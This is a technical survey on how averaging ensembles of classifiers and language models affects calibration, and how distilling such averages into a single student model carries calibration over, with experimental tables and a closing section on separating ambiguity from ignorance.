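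Satopää attributes the underconfidence to forecasters having different information. Suppose two experts share some information and each also has some of their own. The shared information enters through both forecasts, so an equal average gives it full weight, but it gives each expert's private information only half. Averages should therefore work well when most of the information is shared. At a country fair in 1906, 787 people looked at the same ox, and their average guess of its weight was 1,197 pounds, one pound too low. Forecasters of elections and wars may know different things. In the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of such forecasts, researchers made the average more accurate by moving it away from 0.5.

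Shared information only keeps the average as well calibrated as its members, however. It does nothing for teachers that all overstate the same evidence.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, extend the point to questions with many possible answers. They consider an ensemble, a set of models whose predictions a developer combines, here by averaging. The ensemble's confidence in its chosen answer is the average of the members' probabilities for that answer. No member gives that answer more probability than it gives its own first choice, so the ensemble's mean confidence cannot exceed the members' mean confidence. Developers build ensembles because they are usually more accurate than their average member. If the members are calibrated, so that their mean confidence equals their accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member will therefore be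 underconfident.

### Averaged image networks

Rahaman and Thiery tested these predictions with deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks of the same design, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100. "Corrected" means after temperature scaling. Their Brier score adds up the errors over all 100 classes.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
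|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Average of the networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each corrected | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Average of the corrected networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |
| Average, corrected after pooling | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.303 |

The uncorrected networks were overconfident, and averaging them improved calibration. Rahaman and Thiery point out that most early studies of deep ensembles used networks like these, which encouraged the belief that ensembles are inherently calibrated. After each network was corrected separately, averaging raised the ECE to more than six times that of a single network. Wu and Gales's argument explains much of this. The corrected networks had a mean confidence of about 0.71, so their average could not be much more confident, but it was right 78% of the time.

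Some training methods, such as mixup, make networks underconfident from the start. Mixup blends pairs of training pictures and their labels in the same proportion, so the network learns from soft targets. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks this way on CIFAR-100 and averaged them using MC dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with different random parts switched off. The ECE rose from 0.0492 for the individual models to 0.0905 for the ensemble. With SWAG, another way to average many versions of a network, it rose from 0.0334 to 0.0549.

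Larger ensembles made the problem worse, though each added network had less effect. With mixup and only 1,000 training pictures from CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.073 for a single network, 0.124 for four, 0.134 for eight and 0.139 for 15. The factor (1 − 1/K) predicts that four networks should show 80% of the rise seen with 15, and eight networks 94%. The measured shares were 77% and 93%. The match is close, given that the factor comes from the identity for DC and these are ECEs for ten classes. Over the same range the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432, so the larger ensembles gave better predictions overall even though they were underconfident.

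### Pooling first and calibrating afterwards

The remedy is to calibrate the average itself, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate. They average the networks' probabilities and then choose one temperature for the result, using held-out questions with known answers. On the small CIFAR-10 set, this lowered the ECE of the average of 15 networks from 0.139 to 0.032. In all their experiments the best temperature was below 1, which sharpens the probabilities, whereas overconfident single networks need one above 1. Applying one shared temperature to every network before averaging worked about as well, as long as they chose it to calibrate the average. It left the individual networks slightly overconfident, as the two-teacher example would suggest. Using the median of the networks' probabilities, or leaving out extreme ones, did not consistently help.

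The same remedy works for the two teachers. When honest teachers with separate signals agree on 0.8, a temperature of 0.5 turns their average into 0.94 and leaves a split at 0.5, so the result is perfectly calibrated. When overconfident teachers share one signal, a temperature of about 2.1 lowers 0.95 to 0.80. Overconfident teachers who agree average 0.95 whether their signals are separate or shared, so the known answers are needed to tell how often they are right. If the teachers share evidence on some questions but not on others, a single temperature can be right only on average.

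Wu and Gales also calibrated CIFAR-100 ensembles before and after averaging. For LeNet, a small, old design, the uncorrected ensemble had an ECE of 0.116. Separate temperatures for the members lowered it to 0.032, and one temperature applied after averaging lowered it to 0.022. For the larger DenseNet-121, the uncorrected ensemble already had an ECE of 0.016, and no correction clearly improved it. The best temperatures for its members were higher than the ensemble's, so the members were evidently overconfident by about as much as averaging removes. Wu and Gales then combined four different designs, each already calibrated. The combination was slightly underconfident, and one more temperature lowered its ECE from 0.022 to 0.012.

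In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared the approaches on images, graphs, tables and news texts. They recommend choosing one temperature for the whole ensemble rather than one for each member, but the improvements were often modest. On the graph task, adjusting the whole ensemble could make calibration worse. They chose the temperature by log-likelihood, which need not give the lowest ECE. They also found that holding back too many questions for choosing the temperature hurt the ensemble, because its members had less to learn from.

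### Linear and logarithmic pools

A logarithmic pool multiplies the teachers' probabilities instead of adding them. If teacher i gives answer k the probability tᵢₖ, the pool gives it

gₖ = (1/Z) Πᵢ tᵢₖ^wᵢ,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a geometric average. With two possible answers, it amounts to averaging the teachers' log odds.

Which pool a student learns depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, as Krüger notes. The distillation loss described earlier puts the teacher first, which researchers call the forward KL divergence. Summed over several teachers, it is

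Σ wᵢ KL(tᵢ ‖ s) = H(t̄, s) − Σ wᵢ H(tᵢ),

where t̄ is the linear pool and H(tᵢ) is teacher i's entropy. Only the cross-entropy H(t̄, s) depends on the student, and it is smallest when s = t̄. Reversing the order gives

Σ wᵢ KL(s ‖ tᵢ) = KL(s ‖ g) − log Z,

which is smallest when s is the logarithmic pool g. A student trained on the forward divergence from several teachers therefore aims at their linear pool. One trained on the reverse divergence, which is common in on-policy distillation, aims at their logarithmic pool.

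Linear and logarithmic pools can give very different results. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) describe one forecaster who gives two outcomes 0.1% and 99.9% and another who gives them 50% each. The linear pool is about (25%, 75%) and the logarithmic pool about (3%, 97%). Neyman and Roughgarden consider the logarithmic answer more sensible because, if both forecasters are calibrated, the confident one must have strong evidence and the other has none. In their second example, which has three outcomes, one forecaster has nearly ruled out the first outcome and another has nearly ruled out the second. The logarithmic pool gives the third outcome about 95%, while the linear pool gives it only 50%.

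But the logarithmic pool does not fix underconfidence. When two teachers both give a probability of 0.8, it also gives 0.8. It averages the teachers' evidence, but separate pieces of evidence should be added together. In the 99.9% example, if the outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the second forecaster knew nothing, the best combined forecast would be 99.9%, not the pool's 97%. Satopää proves that if the information in calibrated forecasts is finite, no method that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts can use all of it. The logarithmic pool of two yes-or-no forecasts stays between them.

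The logarithmic pool is also vulnerable to one badly mistaken teacher. If the outcome rated at 0.1% happens, the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) is 3.5 for the logarithmic pool and 1.4 for the linear pool. If the expected outcome happens, the losses are 0.03 and 0.29, respectively. The logarithmic pool has the lower average loss as long as the unlikely outcome happens less than about 11% of the time, which is roughly a hundred times the probability the confident teacher gave it.

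The logarithmic pool doesn't work for teachers that give only an answer. If seven teachers are certain of 1912 and three are certain of 1915, at least one teacher gives each date a probability of zero, so the product is zero for every date. If each teacher instead gives its date 0.99 and the other date 0.01, the linear pool gives 1912 a probability of 0.70 and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.86. At 0.999 and 0.001, the linear pool still gives 0.70, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.94. The logarithmic pool's result depends heavily on how extreme the teachers' probabilities are, and developers often have the least reason to trust the extreme ones.

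### Language models as teachers

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a question with four options, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the best available teachers therefore tends to mean choosing teachers that make the same mistakes.

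More recent models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 would mean that their failures are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder test. Using models from different companies hardly reduced it. On the mixture, the correlation was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On the harder test, it was 0.40 and 0.38.

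Errors were even more strongly correlated in forecasts of real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had a mean correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Part of any such correlation also reflects events that nobody could have foreseen. If three forecasters all give an event 60% and it does not happen, they have the same error, even if 60% was the right estimate.

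Correlated errors limit how much additional teachers can help. If the errors of every two estimates have a correlation of ρ, averaging N estimates reduces random error only as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' rough estimates of unknown quantities. At that correlation, 30 estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more could never raise this above 1/0.59, or about 1.7. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images behaved like only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for combined yes-or-no decisions, where the error rate levels off above zero as equally correlated models are added. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman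 and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of forecasting research, warns that combining forecasts based on much the same information is unlikely to improve accuracy.

Whether shared errors make a pool of language models overconfident is harder to say, because it depends on how often the models agree compared with how often they are right. Published figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose each model in a large pool answers 70% of questions correctly. With Chen's correlation of 0.46, two models are both right on 59% of questions and both wrong on 19%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, as on HELM, they agree on a further 11% of questions. Total agreement then equals the accuracy of 70%, so the vote shares would be neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. If accuracy were 50% and the other figures stayed the same, the models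 would agree 58% of the time and the vote shares would be overconfident. At 90% accuracy, they would agree 88% of the time and the shares would be slightly underconfident. The figures from Chen and HELM come from different models and questions, so the calculation shows only that a pool's calibration can change with the difficulty of the questions.

Teachers whose errors balance out over all questions can also be confidently wrong together on a group of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91% and at least one model was right on 98%. Chen found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (about 5%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations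 between pairs of models predicted. When no teacher gives the right answer, no weighting of their answers can recover it. Pairwise correlations do not show how often this happens, and a developer can find out only by checking the teachers on questions with known answers.

In *Simple Yet Effective*, Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025) directly tested the calibration of combined language models. They asked four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each yes-or-no question ten times and used each model's share of "yes" answers as its predicted probability. Their method, MUSE, averages a subset of these predictions, chosen separately for each question. One version starts with the most confident prediction and adds others until disagreement within the subset rises by more than a set amount. The table compares this version with a plain average of the models on three prediction tasks based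 on hospital records.

| Prediction | ECE, plain average | ECE, MUSE | AUROC, plain average | AUROC, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of three days or more | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.033 | 0.350 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Death in hospital | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

MUSE separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the plain average did, but its calibration was no better on any of the three and far worse on one. For stays of three days or more, Kruse and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.41 and an ECE of 0.07 for the plain average, which are hard to reconcile. With two outcomes, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is at most 0.25 and the miscalibration penalty cannot exceed the ECE, so the score should be no more than about 0.32. At least one of the figures must be wrong unless the two measures use different definitions.

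On other tasks, no method was best on every measure. In predicting heart attacks, the average of all four models had a Brier score of 0.244, better than any single model's, but two of the single models had a lower ECE. One of those two had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the largest model's sampled answers had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.63. The best-calibrated MUSE combination had a worse ECE, 0.38, but a better AUROC, 0.72.

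The identity for averages suggests a weakness in choosing predictions that agree. Disagreement lowers an average's confidence, and MUSE removes some of that disagreement. This is reasonable when the rejected predictions are noise. But if the remaining models agree because they make the same error, the rejected predictions may have been the only sign that the answer was in doubt.

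## Training one student on the teachers' average

An averaged ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every teacher has to run on every new question. Distilling the average into one student moves that compute to training, so only the student has to run on new questions. Whether the student is as well calibrated as the ensemble depends on how well it predicts the teachers' average on questions it has not seen.

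The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train K teachers separately, often as copies of one design with different random starting points.
2. Run every teacher on each training question and average their probabilities with equal weights.
3. Store the averages as soft targets.
4. Train a new model on a weighted mixture of these soft targets and the known answers.

Training on the known answers as well as the teachers' average can correct some of the teachers' overconfidence. Suppose the average gives its first choice 0.9 on a group of similar questions, but that choice is right only 70% of the time. If the average and the known answers have equal weight, the mean target for the first choice is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8. A student that cannot tell these questions apart learns 0.8. If the average had been calibrated at 0.7, the mean target would also be 0.7. A student that memorises the individual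 answers loses this correction.

The student usually learns from the same questions the teachers were trained on. The teachers may agree on those questions with near certainty but still disagree on new questions of the same kind. The averages the student learns from then contain little of the uncertainty that made the ensemble well calibrated.

### Names and translations

The main early experiment is in *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (Reich, Mueller and Andrews, 2020). One of its two tasks was entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and so on in news texts. For each language, they trained two sets of nine teachers on top of BERT, an earlier language model. They gave each teacher in a set its own random start and held back a different tenth of the training texts to decide when to stop training it. In the student's loss, they weighted the teachers'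 average five times as heavily as the known labels.

Most words in a news text are not names, so an ordinary ECE would mainly measure easy cases. Reich and colleagues therefore used a balanced ECE. For each type of name, they took the 2N most confident predictions, where N is the number of words whose true label was that type. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of the model's predicted names that are correct with the share of real names it found.

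One set of teachers labelled each word independently, while the other used a conditional random field (CRF), which also accounts for which labels tend to follow one another. The students always labelled words independently.

| Texts and teachers | ECE, single model | ECE, nine averaged | ECE, student | F1, single model | F1, nine averaged | F1, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, independent | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
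| German, independent | 0.085 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| English, CRF | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| German, CRF | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

With independent teachers, the student kept about 90% of the ensemble's calibration improvement in English and about two-thirds of it in German. The single models had a small advantage in this comparison because they trained on all the texts.

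The English student of CRF teachers lost most of the ensemble's gain in calibration. Its ECE of 0.043 was almost twice the ensemble's and barely better than a single CRF model's. A single independent model, at 0.055, is a fairer comparison because the student also labels words independently, but even by that standard the student kept less than 40% of the improvement. Students with fewer CRF teachers did better, at 0.036 with three and 0.035 with six, so more teachers did not help here. In German, the student was slightly better calibrated than its CRF teachers' average. Reich and colleagues suggest that CRF probabilities may average poorly word by word but still make good targets. This might explain the German result, but not the English one, where the average was very well calibrated. They report only one student for each setting, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

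Reich and colleagues' other task was translation between English and German. Storing the teachers' probabilities for all 32,000 tokens at every position would have taken about 17 terabytes, so they kept only the 64 most probable tokens, which took 64 gigabytes regardless of the number of teachers. BLEU, in the table below, scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

| Model | ECE, English to German | BLEU | ECE, German to English | BLEU |
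|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, hard targets | 0.037 | 27.1 | 0.049 | 30.6 |
| Single, label smoothing | 0.035 | 27.5 | 0.023 | 31.0 |
| Seven averaged, hard targets | 0.010 | 28.7 | 0.015 | 32.7 |
| Seven averaged, label smoothing | 0.068 | 28.8 | 0.057 | 33.0 |
| Student of the seven hard-target models | 0.011 | 28.3 | 0.015 | 31.8 |

The students' ECE was almost the same as the ensembles', but the students lost some of the ensembles' gain in translation quality. They were also slightly less well calibrated than the ensembles on less likely tokens. Over the five most probable tokens at each position, the German-to-English student had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.004 for the ensemble and 0.015 for a single model.

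Averaging models trained with label smoothing roughly doubled their ECE in both directions. Smoothing had already made the single models underconfident, and averaging made this worse because it lowers confidence relative to accuracy. Reich and colleagues therefore used only models trained on hard targets as teachers.

### Several teachers, soft targets or better answers

Unlike the single models, the students in these experiments learned from several teachers and from soft targets, and they also gave better answers. Any of these differences could have improved their calibration. Training a student on one teacher's soft targets would help to separate the causes, but every student that Reich and colleagues trained had at least three teachers.

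Their German experiments do include two remedies that need no teacher at all. The table gives the results for models that label words independently.

| German model | Balanced ECE | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single, hard targets | 0.085 | 81.7 |
| Single, label smoothing | 0.053 | 80.5 |
| Single, temperature scaling | 0.041 | 81.7 |
| Student of nine | 0.057 | 82.9 |
| Student of nine, after temperature scaling of the ensemble | 0.036 | 84.3 |

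Label smoothing alone gave slightly better calibration than nine teachers, and temperature scaling gave clearly better calibration. The five models rank in the same order on a balanced version of the Brier score. The teachers mainly improved accuracy. However, unlike temperature scaling, distillation needs no held-out labelled texts. When such texts are available, the two methods work well together, as the last row shows.

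In the translation results, some of the calibration the student seemed to inherit from its teachers may have come from milder smoothing. Half of the student's loss came from the known tokens, which Reich and colleagues smoothed with α = 0.1. This amounts to smoothing the whole target with α = 0.05. Single models were overconfident with no smoothing and underconfident at 0.1, so a single model at 0.05 might have been close to calibrated without any teachers, but Reich and colleagues did not train one.

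Better answers can reduce overconfidence, since a model that is right more often at the same confidence has a smaller gap between its confidence and its accuracy. But calibration can also improve without better answers. Reich and colleagues also averaged three snapshots of one English-to-German model, saved at different points in a single training run. The ECE fell from 0.037 to 0.011, while BLEU fell slightly, from 27.1 to 27.0. The German model with label smoothing also became better calibrated while its F1 fell.

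### What one teacher can pass on

Training on a single teacher's soft targets can be enough to improve calibration. Hebbalaguppe, Baranwal and colleagues, in *Calibration Transfer via Knowledge Distillation* (2024), trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, without calibrating it, and then trained a second network of the same design on the first one's soft targets. The ECE fell from 0.033 to 0.010, and accuracy stayed at 89.9%.

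The same treatment failed on CIFAR-100, where a student had an ECE of 0.112 without a teacher and 0.152 with an uncalibrated teacher whose own ECE was 0.130. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues then calibrated the teacher during its training with MDCA, a penalty for differences between the mean confidence in a class and how often the class occurs. This brought the teacher's ECE down to 0.016 and its student's to 0.010. Nearly all of the student's improvement was available without a teacher, since it reached 0.014 when trained with the penalty itself and 0.013 with label smoothing. The calibrated teacher's student was more accurate, at 71.1% compared with 68.5% for the penalty and 70.1% for label smoothing.

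Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also prove, for linear models only, that a student is calibrated if and only if its teacher is. In their proof, a student that relies almost entirely on its teacher ends up with almost the same weights. Their test of calibration is weak, because it requires only that the probabilities add up to the number of positive cases, so overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel. The CIFAR-10 network was much better calibrated than its teacher, so the result does not carry over directly to deep networks.

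For language models, the kind of training target affects what the student's confidence measures. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared students trained on a teacher's full distribution with students trained only on its most probable token. The confidence of the single-token students matched how often the teacher would have chosen the same token, but the confidence of the full-distribution students did not. The single-token students were therefore calibrated to the teacher, which matches the truth only where the teacher is right.

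Shum, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested in *FIRST* whether correcting a teacher's probabilities before training a student on them makes the student better calibrated. They fine-tuned a large language model as the teacher, stored its probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each position, and chose a temperature that minimised the teacher's ECE on held-out questions. They then trained a student with 7 billion parameters on the corrected probabilities. They compared it with a student trained on the uncorrected probabilities and another trained on the known answers as hard targets, using three model families and four tests for each.

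Uncorrected soft targets gave a lower ECE than hard targets in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Correcting the teacher lowered the ECE further in 11 comparisons and made no difference in the other. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the Llama 1 student had an ECE of 0.118 with hard targets, 0.094 with uncorrected soft targets and 0.029 with corrected ones. Higher accuracy cannot explain all of the improvement, because one student of an uncorrected teacher had less than half the ECE of its hard-target counterpart (0.097 against 0.216) despite being slightly less accurate (27.7% against 28.3%).

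These figures describe the probability of a single answer token, and better calibration there may not change how the model words its answer. When Shum and colleagues asked whether Oslo or Helsinki is farther north, all three kinds of student wrote the same unhedged sentence, wrongly naming Oslo. The hard-target student had a confidence of 0.92 in that answer and the student of the corrected teacher had 0.52, but a user could not have seen this difference in the text.

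A teacher can also become too uncertain. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) test a method called Calibrated Uncertainty Distillation on classifying short texts. They first reward the teacher during training for spreading its probability more widely on questions it gets wrong or finds hard. If its first choice on a training question is still wrong, they move part of that choice's probability to the right answer. The student then learns from the resulting probabilities.

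On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions in 77 categories, Kim and colleagues report that their method had an ECE of 0.28 on wrong answers, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for three other distillation methods. But accuracy among wrong answers is zero, so ECE here is the mean confidence in them, and a model with no confidence in anything would score best. Over all answers, the new method did worst, with an ECE of 0.359 compared with 0.039 to 0.076 for the others. Its students were right more than 90% of the time, but their mean confidence was below 0.6. Kim and colleagues regard this underconfidence as safer than overconfidence.

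The student was nevertheless better at ranking its answers by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.83 for ordinary distillation. Label smoothing often does the reverse, improving calibration but worsening the ranking. A temperature below 1 might correct much of this student's underconfidence. It would be harder to fix a well-calibrated student whose confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

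### One teacher compared with five

A direct comparison would train the same student on one soft teacher and on several. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, comes close. The task was to identify which of 102 web services an encrypted internet connection belonged to, mainly from the size, direction and timing of its packets. Abbasi trained the same small network on the average of five teachers, on one wider teacher of nearly equal accuracy, and without a teacher. Abbasi set out the main hypotheses before computing any test results, and the tests covered 35 weeks of real traffic.

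The table gives each student's log loss after temperature scaling and its macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the services. The last column is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better for log loss and this area.

| How the student trained | Log loss | Macro-F1 | Risk–coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|
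| No teacher | 0.609 | 0.806 | 0.020 |
| No teacher, label smoothing | 0.561 | 0.797 | 0.023 |
| One wide teacher, T = 4 | 0.582 | 0.789 | 0.023 |
| Five teachers averaged, T = 4 | 0.565 | 0.790 | 0.023 |
| Five teachers averaged, T = 1 | 0.601 | 0.806 | 0.020 |

At T = 4, training on one teacher's answers lowered the student's log loss by 0.027, and training on the average of five lowered it by 0.044. But label smoothing with no teacher lowered it by 0.048. Disagreement among the five teachers may not have caused their advantage over one. The ensemble had a lower log loss than the wide network (0.447 against 0.480), so it may just have been a better teacher. Log loss depends on discrimination as well as calibration, and temperature scaling had already removed any general overconfidence.

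The ensemble was about 96% accurate and very sure of its answers, so its targets at T = 1 were almost hard labels, and its student hardly differed from one trained without a teacher. Raising the temperature passed on more of the teachers' uncertainty, but it lowered accuracy and, like label smoothing, worsened the risk–coverage area. Students trained on softer targets were less useful for deciding which answers to withhold, partly because they made more mistakes.

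The soft targets carried information about individual connections. Abbasi ranked the connections by how unfamiliar they were to each network. At T = 4, each student's ranking was slightly closer to its own teacher's than the ranking of a student trained without a teacher. A student trained only on the ensemble's top answers was no closer. This fits the earlier point that hard targets leave out a teacher's uncertainty. However, a student can learn which connections its teacher is less certain about without becoming better calibrated.

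Overconfidence can pass to a student in the same way. In another experiment, Abbasi gave some teachers an extra input that partly revealed the right answer. The students never received this input, so it could affect them only through the teachers' soft targets. Their ECE was still about 0.009 higher than that of students whose teachers had trained without a useful clue.

### More teachers and more varied teachers

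Adding teachers brings diminishing returns even when their errors are independent and equally large, because the variance of the average's error then falls as 1/K, where K is the number of teachers (*Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, 2026). In an experiment consistent with this, *Improving Respiratory Sound Classification with Architecture-Agnostic Knowledge Distillation from Ensembles* (2025) used recordings of breathing and varied the number of teachers from none to 30. The ensemble's score kept rising as teachers were added, but a student trained on their average scored highest with five. One suggested explanation is that with more teachers the student fits their answers to the training questions too closely.

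Variety among the teachers also matters, and how much they differ depends on the questions. *The Professor* (2026) used the same two teachers on several sets of images. On everyday objects they gave nearly the same probabilities, so a student learned little more from their average than from one of them. On satellite pictures they complemented each other. Both experiments show when extra teachers improve a student's answers, but neither measured calibration, so they only suggest when extra teachers might improve that too.

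Teachers with different specialities are the most promising case, because the student can learn different things from them. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors*, use a Bayesian method that keeps such teachers separate for longer. It starts with a prior, a distribution over the student's possible parameters before the student learns from the known answers. For each training question, the prior has one component centred on each teacher's probabilities, and teachers that are more certain get more weight. The method then updates the prior with the known answers and draws many plausible sets of parameters from the result. The spread of the predictions from these sets contributes to the measure of the student's uncertainty.

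Fang and colleagues show that ordinary distillation from several teachers amounts to updating a separate prior for each teacher and combining the results in a logarithmic pool. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the student is trained to match a linear pool, because the linear pool combines the teachers' probabilities for each answer, while the logarithmic pool combines beliefs about the student's parameters.

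The difference matters when teachers disagree sharply. In a simple example, Fang and colleagues centre two priors on 2 and 6 and add data with a mean of 3.5. Their method keeps two peaks, with the one nearer the data slightly higher. Ordinary distillation gives a single value between the peaks, so the student can learn an answer that no teacher gave.

The researchers tested their new method on artificial data, where the true probability of each answer is known. In one simulation, each of two teachers was right more than 80% of the time in its own region of the data and about 40% of the time in the other's region. A student trained on their equal average was 72% accurate, and its probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.08 against the true ones. With equal weights, the new method reached 79% accuracy and an error of 0.02. With more weight on the more certain teacher, it reached 83% accuracy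 and an error of 0.01. Combining ordinary distillation with a standard Bayesian neural network still left an error of 0.07, so the Bayesian treatment alone does not account for the gain.

Fang and colleagues also checked the student's intervals for the log probability of the right answer, a measure of how surprising that answer should be. In both of their simulations, the version with unequal weights produced 85%, 90% and 95% intervals that contained the true value about as often as intended. In the second simulation, which had three teachers and five possible answers, the other methods missed the intended rate by up to ten percentage points.

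Their two real tasks give weaker evidence. One student learned from two large models to predict where in a cell a protein is found, and another learned from three specialists to read digits in different colour schemes. The protein student was less certain about proteins that occur in several places, and the digits that the other student was least certain about were visibly hard to read. These patterns are sensible, but Fang and colleagues report neither calibration error nor interval coverage for either task, so it is unknown whether the students were as uncertain as they should have been.

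Giving more weight to the more certain teacher is also risky. It works if specialists are less certain outside their own field, but an overconfident teacher would get the most weight on the questions where it is confidently wrong. Calibrating each teacher on questions from every field would reduce this risk, though the developer would need known answers from all of those fields.

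## Two reasons why teachers disagree

Teachers may disagree because a question has no single right answer, or because some of them don't know the right answer. The first is ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, which no better model could remove. The second is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce. A student trained on the average of the teachers' predictions learns one probability for each answer, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. If the student gives an answer a 50% probability, a user can't tell whether looking the matter up would help.

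### One X-ray and two doctors

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose it gives 50% to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group might be truly ambiguous, so that half of all doctors would recommend a cast for it. Or half of the scans might clearly need a cast and the other half clearly not, and the model cannot tell them apart. The prediction is perfectly calibrated either way. (The "truth" about a scan here is the spread of opinion among doctors.)

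If a researcher collects one doctor's opinion on each scan, half of the opinions will be "cast" in both situations. No number of such labels can separate them as long as the model cannot distinguish the scans. Opinions from two doctors, chosen at random and working separately, can:

| The two opinions | All scans ambiguous | Even mix of clear scans |
|---|---|---|
| Both "cast" | 25% | 50% |
| Both "no cast" | 25% | 50% |
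| One of each | 50% | 0% |

A real group may lie between these extremes. Let q be the share of doctors who would recommend a cast for a particular scan, and let m be the average of q over the group. Two random opinions on a scan differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and a little algebra gives

variance of q = m(1 − m) − ½ × (share of pairs that differ).

The variance measures the model's ignorance, which is how much the scans differ in ways the model does not capture. If m is 0.5 and 30% of the pairs differ, the variance is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Ignorance is then 40% of the total uncertainty of 0.25, and ambiguity is the other 60%.

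### Higher-order calibration

A model needs to output more than one probability to report this difference. A higher-order predictor outputs a distribution over probabilities. For the ambiguous scans it should put all its weight on 50%, and for the clear ones it should put half on 0% and half on 100%. Write f(x) for the output on scan x, [x] for the group of scans that get the same output, and f*([x]) for the actual mix of answer distributions in that group. The model is higher-order calibrated if

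f(x) = f*([x]) for every x.

Nobody observes a scan's whole answer distribution, only answers drawn from it. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore define k-th-order calibration, which requires a match only in what k answers per scan can reveal:

f(x) = projₖ f*([x]).

Here projₖ replaces each answer distribution in the mix with the share of each answer among k random draws from it. With k = 1, the condition is ordinary calibration. As k grows, it approaches the full definition, and the remaining gap is at most the number of possible answers divided by 2√k.

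A higher-order predictor's total uncertainty splits into two parts. If p is a distribution drawn from its output, p̄ is the average of these distributions and H is the entropy, then

H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)]).

The first term estimates ambiguity and the bracket estimates ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if the model is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of ambiguity equals the true average ambiguity of the scans in the group. The result needs no assumptions about the data, but it applies only to the average. If a group contains both clear and ambiguous scans, the model gives them all the same intermediate estimate.

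Two answers per scan are enough to estimate a group's average entropy if we replace Shannon entropy, H, with 4q(1 − q), the version of entropy that corresponds to the Brier score. This quantity is twice the chance that two answers differ, so doubling the share of pairs that differ gives the group's average. Shannon entropy needs more answers because two opinions on a 50–50 scan agree half the time, and a pair that agrees seems to have no entropy.

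Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on two sets of pictures that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small pictures with at least 50 labels each, and FER+ has about 36,000 photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion shown. They trained an ordinary network on single labels and grouped the pictures by its predictions. They then used k labels per picture to learn the mix in each group, and compared the estimated ambiguity with the Shannon entropy of people's labels on other pictures.

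| Labels per picture | Error in estimated ambiguity, CIFAR-10H | Error in estimated ambiguity, FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
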